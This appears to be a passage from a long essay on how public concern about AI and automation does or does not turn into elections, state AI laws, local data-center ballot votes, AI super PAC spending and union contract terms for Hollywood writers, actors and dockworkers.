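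The experiment also used a 2023 chatbot that helped with short tasks. Someone who watched a current AI agent finish a whole project without help might feel much less secure. The more durable result may be that people can want both fewer limits on AI and more help for workers. A poll that combined the two attitudes into "support for government action" would show almost no change.

### Misplaced blame

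Wu (2021) argues in *Misattributed blame?* that some workers threatened by automation may instead blame immigrants and foreign competition, partly because politicians do. Immigrants and foreign workers are easy to portray as rivals, and a tariff or a border wall sounds like a simple remedy. Machines are harder to attack, because most people like what technology does for them and few would give up cash machines to save tellers' jobs.

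Wu matched respondents' descriptions of their work in a national survey from the 2016 US election to occupations, and then to outside estimates of each occupation's automation risk. Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. After adjustment for education, income, party, nationalism and other traits, the odds of a more restrictive answer were about 1.6 times as high on immigration and 1.4 times as high on trade at the highest possible risk as at the lowest. Without those adjustments the figures were about 2.3 and 2.1, so other differences between workers accounted for much of the link.

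The most convincing check is limited to workers in sectors that do not compete with imports. These workers had little reason to fear foreign goods, yet those at higher automation risk were still more hostile to trade, by about as much as in the full sample. But Wu used an outside estimate of risk rather than workers' own beliefs, so the survey does not show that they felt threatened by machines and mistakenly blamed trade. High-risk jobs may also differ from others in ways that the survey did not measure.

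*Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which participants decided what percentage of different kinds of workers a company should lay off. Those who read that the company was automating chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants than those who read that it was restructuring. Participants seem to have protected native-born workers first when jobs became scarce, rather than simply blaming immigrants, who had not caused the automation. *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) similarly concludes from a survey experiment that people who generally like technology respond to its threat by supporting policies against outsiders, which they think will improve wages and job prospects at home.

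That explanation could account for Zhang's result. If people want to restrict immigration to reserve the remaining jobs for their own group, telling them that machines are the bigger threat gives them no reason to change their minds. The correction should have had more effect if they had merely been mistaken about the cause.

But people do not always turn to trade barriers when they hear about automation. In the four-country experiment by Magistro and colleagues, restrictions on trade and on skilled immigrants were the least popular responses to a company's new technology. Participants had just read that the technology was responsible. In Wu's 2016 survey, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Most Americans now expect AI to reduce job opportunities, so workers are probably much less likely to overlook technology as a threat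 to jobs.

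## From public opinion to elections, laws and union contracts

Wide support for AI rules does not guarantee that anyone will write them. Politicians respond to voters they might lose and to groups that can help or hurt them, and a poll on regulation does not measure either kind of pressure. Workers can also seek rules through a union, which can bargain with an employer without first persuading the wider public.

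### Why a majority may not be enough

The main obstacle is low salience. Suppose a member of Congress represents 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 want strict AI rules and 30,000 do not. If 1% of the supporters would switch their vote over the issue, the member loses 700 votes by opposing the rules. If 4% of the opponents would switch, perhaps because they build data centers or work for a technology company, the member loses 1,200 votes by supporting the rules, so siding with the minority is safer.

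A party also has little reason to raise an issue if few voters think either party is better on it. AI was such an issue in AP-NORC's September poll, even though 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say*, saw an opening for whichever party could convince the public that it had the right approach to AI.

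Organized opposition makes a party's first move riskier. A rule that costs one company hundreds of millions of dollars gives that company a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while each person the rule protects may gain too little to write a letter. It is also unclear who will lose from AI. A steelworker whose plant has closed knows she has lost her job, but a 30-year-old accountant doesn't know whether AI will replace him by 2030, so he is hard to recruit to a campaign for people AI has displaced.

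### An experiment with real petitions

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tried to explain why parties had given AI so little attention. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents knew little about AI. In the control group, only 24% knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, but 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

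The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician forecast fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

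Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
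| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

"Intervene" could mean subsidies as well as restrictions, so the 64% does not measure demand for regulation. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, though the evidence on regulation was borderline. The pessimistic statement made people want politicians to act but did not draw them toward any particular rule, with one exception. Its readers were more in favor of taxing companies that use robots than readers of the optimistic statement.

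Two of the three statements reduced "mobilization potential", the effect attributed to politicizing AI in the paper's subtitle. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what a campaigner for rules would use, raised demand for action but barely changed willingness to sign. The experiment is therefore evidence that a speech may not turn concern into action, but not that warnings backfire.

Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition and about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes. Some of the gap comes from the survey design, because the polling company allowed the link to Change.org only at the end. Saying yes is also easier than signing, which takes a few minutes and a name. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the US population would be 6.8 million signatures, but that assumes somebody invites every American individually, straight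 after a survey on the subject, which no campaign can do. Battiston and colleagues also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects only on stated willingness to sign.

Of those who did sign a petition, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists.

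The researchers use these results to explain why parties avoid AI. Populist parties look for issues that divide people, and AI pushes people toward the middle. Established parties of the left and right cannot easily offer their usual remedies, because gloomy messages create little extra demand for redistribution or for regulating big technology companies. And since nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be, no party knows which voters to court. A follow-up of 2,991 respondents about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views. With around 750 people in each group, it would probably have missed an effect that had shrunk by half, but the result still gives a politician planning a speech reason to be discouraged.

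### Congress and the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

The margin exaggerates how one-sided the dispute was. The ban was in serious contention until Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, withdrew from a compromise she had negotiated with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate. Cruz then voted to remove the ban too. Blackburn wanted to preserve state laws like Tennessee's, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. Opposition from people defending existing state laws explains the result better than public opinion does, although favorable opinion must have made it easier for senators to change sides. The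 vote created no rules for AI but left states free to write them, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

States have been much more active than Congress. In 2025 legislators in all 50 states introduced bills on AI, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures. Public opinion does little to explain which bills succeeded, because it hardly varied between them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have exposed developers of the largest models to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a narrower bill that requires those developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people.

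Americans rate protecting workers about as highly as keeping AI under human control, so the polls gave no reason to expect that the safety bill would pass and the workplace bill would fail. The bills differed more in the opposition they faced than in their public support. The safety law applies to a handful of companies, and one of them, Anthropic, had endorsed it. The workplace bill would have covered employers in every industry, and they lobbied against it.

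### Data centers on the ballot

Public opinion has had its most direct effect on data centers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes how the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland for data centers in February 2026. Residents collected enough signatures to put the rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% of voters still overturned the rezonings.

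Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41, and that side won 40. The two probably differ on which measures qualify, since several on Lundry's longer list never used the words "data center". In both counts, the only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of large industrial projects.

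These votes avoid most of the obstacles that stop a bill. Voters didn't have to weigh data centers against inflation or immigration, and they decided the result directly, without legislators. But the places that voted were largely self-selected, because a local measure usually needs organized opponents to get it on the ballot. All 47 measures together also drew only about 260,000 votes. The exit polls, in which 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community, are better evidence that opposition is widespread.

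Voters rejected concrete things more firmly than they supported procedures. The restricting side averaged 81% when the question was whether people wanted data centers, and 79% on specific projects. It averaged 51% on the five measures that only set up a process, such as requiring a public vote on large developments, though this is a small sample and Harwood pulls the average down. Most AI laws also set up procedures, such as audits, reports or risk assessments, and they may be less popular on a ballot than "more regulation" is in a poll.

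Opposition to data centers also comes only partly from opposition to AI. In a national survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, 15% named harms from AI, and 15% named strain on the power grid. Lundry concludes that people were voting about the cost of living, and that a data center was the only part of it they could vote down.

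Focus groups suggest that an older fear, of factories without workers, also contributed to objections to data centers. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard participants describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The complaint has more to do with that fear than with electric bills. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the same discussion that broader anxiety about AI had affected how people saw the buildings, and cautioned against dismissing their practical objections as irrational.

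### How much AI mattered to voters

The answer depends heavily on the question.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot.ai, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot.ai, asked "did it influence you at all?" first | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 33% |
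| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were a crucial factor | about 25% |
| TrueDot.ai | Data centers were their most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

TrueDot.ai's figures of 57% and 33% come from an experiment. The firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves and gave one half a chance to say that data centers had not influenced them before asking how much they had been influenced. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 24-point gap, which is about eleven times its standard error. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number. That doesn't invalidate the random split, but it is a reason to be careful about which of the firm's figures to repeat.

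Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on the exit polls, in which a majority treated data centers as important. But exit polls can overstate an issue's weight because they let people call any number of issues important. In NBC's poll, 90% called government corruption important and 89% the cost of living, and the war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked well above AI. The 1% and 3% figures understate AI's weight because they count only people who put it first. An issue that ranks fifth for most voters can still decide a close race if the candidates differ enough on it.

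Some candidates bet that opposing data centers would win votes. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. In an August memo, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the new Democratic senator from Texas, James Talarico, had called for an end to a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Governor Greg Abbott, had wanted a moratorium until the legislature could act. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) found similar positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas,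 Ohio and Georgia.

These victories are weak evidence that the data center issue won votes, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and took control of Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and voted Republican regardless. A researcher could test this better by comparing the swing in counties where a company had proposed a data center with the swing in similar counties without a proposal.

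The behavior of incumbents is more informative. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, courted data center investment but later called on developers to supply their own electricity or pay for new generation. Both Shapiro, who won another term, and Abbott, who lost, became more skeptical as the election approached, according to the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo, who acknowledged that he had not seen their private polling. Politicians act on what they think voters will punish, so if they believe data centers lose them votes, they can adopt new rules even if they are mistaken.

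### What the AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the midterms. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

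The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of the most advanced models. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's congressional primary in June, or 42% of their primary spending. Bores, whom Leading the Future had attacked, lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

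Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and took this as a sign that the networks knew how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's biggest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money in twelve of the competitive races called by the morning after the election, and their side lost nine of them, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

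The money was not necessarily wasted. Most of the seats were safe, so the donations could not change who won, but members of Congress may still remember who helped them. The industry's losses are also weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because many of its candidates were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. States write most AI laws, and *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that committees have also been spending on state races.

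### Have events overtaken the 2024 experiment?

Battiston and colleagues explained why parties had left AI alone. That has changed in one respect, because in 2026 candidates for the Senate and for governor built campaigns partly on data centers. The parties in Congress have also diverged on data centers. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republican lawmakers average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

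There are now signs of a party advantage as well. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point lead among battleground voters on AI data centers. Climate Power, the campaign group that released the figure, has an interest in Democrats believing it. The Associated Press poll a month earlier asked all adults, not just battleground voters, about AI in general, so both results could be right.

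The researchers thought parties avoided AI because nobody could tell who would lose. Parties no longer avoid AI as they did, but the explanation still fits. A data center makes the losers easier to identify because it has an address, neighbors, a power bill and a council that must vote by a certain date. Job losses still have none of these, and they led to far less legislation in 2026. Asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, Mamo said there was no robust set of policies yet and noted how hard it is to establish that automation caused a particular layoff.

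Nobody has repeated the experiment with a statement about data centers. The result might well differ, because a local petition has one specific goal and signers can tell whether it worked.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump's statements on AI risk changed several times in the autumn of 2026, in more than one direction. On September 13, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that the next day he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail. Ten days later he said the guardrail was the Justice Department, and Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*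 (2026) quoted him as saying "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

Trump's tone softened after the election. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working on them with Democrats, provided the US did not fall into "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). By November 19 he was warning against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). A Euronews article from the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), describes Trump rejecting international rules while China's leader called for cooperation on safety.

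The November interview took place less than a week after the midterms, which suggests that the result influenced it. Democrats had just won Congress, so the White House would need their votes for any AI law, and that alone could explain the friendlier language. The change in wording is weak evidence of a change in policy. A bill with the president's support or a decision to stop challenging state laws would be much better evidence.

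The US government did act on AI in those weeks, to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. As in South Korea after the AlphaGo match, a story about falling behind a rival led to government action sooner than a story about harm to the public did.

### Union contracts

Unions avoid several obstacles that hold back legislation. Their members already know which jobs are at stake, the contract has an expiry date, and the employer has to reply. Members also tend to want limits on how machines are used. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

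#### Hollywood

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. Pay and streaming residuals were at least as important as AI in both disputes.

Under the writers' contract, AI cannot be credited as a writer. Text it produces does not count as source material, which matters because writers earn less for adapting existing material than for writing an original script. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and must tell the writer if any material it provides was generated by AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

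The actors' contract focuses on digital replicas of real performers. A studio needs a performer's consent to make a replica, must describe the intended use reasonably specifically, and must pay for it. Protection is weaker for "synthetic performers", invented characters who don't resemble any particular person. A producer who wants to use one in place of a human actor must notify the union and bargain over it, but does not need the union's permission. Writers ratified their contract with 99% in favor, and actors ratified theirs with 78%. The AI terms were one of the main objections among actors who voted no.

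Gallup found in August 2023 that 72% of Americans sided with the striking writers over the studios. That support probably made it easier for the strikers to hold out, but the studios settled because they had almost nothing to film. The public supported the strikes without having to demand a law, which suggests that opinion can help a union even when the issue matters little in elections.

The writers' contract expired on May 1, 2026, and the actors' on June 30, so the unions had to renegotiate both after AI video had improved a great deal. The obvious subjects were the two gaps left in 2023, training and synthetic performers. Before the talks, people in SAG-AFTRA discussed charging studios a fee for each synthetic performer, which they called the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character whose creators had promoted her as an actress. The fee would apply the 1930s proposal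 to tax labor-saving machines to one industry, through a contract. It would have to be close to an actor's pay to remove the incentive to replace actors, and studios have good reason to resist a fee that high.

Contract terms can also become law. In 2024 California made it much harder to enforce a contract that lets a studio use a performer's digital replica but doesn't give a reasonably specific description of that use. SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for the law, and the law's key phrase closely follows the union's contract. The law covers performers who have never been in a union, whom the strike could not protect directly.

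#### The ports

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, first agreed with employers on a 61.5% raise over six years, which takes the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. The agreement keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which work without any human involvement. Employers may still introduce semi-automated cranes, but they must agree on staffing with the union and reportedly must add at least one worker for each extra crane.

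In the 1960 West Coast agreement, dockworkers gave employers the right to mechanize in exchange for money. In the 2025 agreement, dockworkers got a large raise and kept a veto over the most complete form of automation, which is better for union members if it lasts. It may not be better for everyone else, since slower ports raise the price of the goods that pass through them, and the people who pay those prices are not represented in the negotiations.

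In December 2024, a month before the settlement, Trump met the union's leaders and wrote that the money saved by automating ports was nowhere near worth the harm to American workers. The people who stood to lose were easy to identify. About 45,000 dockworkers knew which cranes they objected to, and their strike had just closed ports from Maine to Texas.

Few American workers are in that position. Only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, are among the least organized. The dockworkers' agreement runs until September 30, 2030, while customer service agents without a contract have to rely on whatever rules Congress or a state legislature passes before then.
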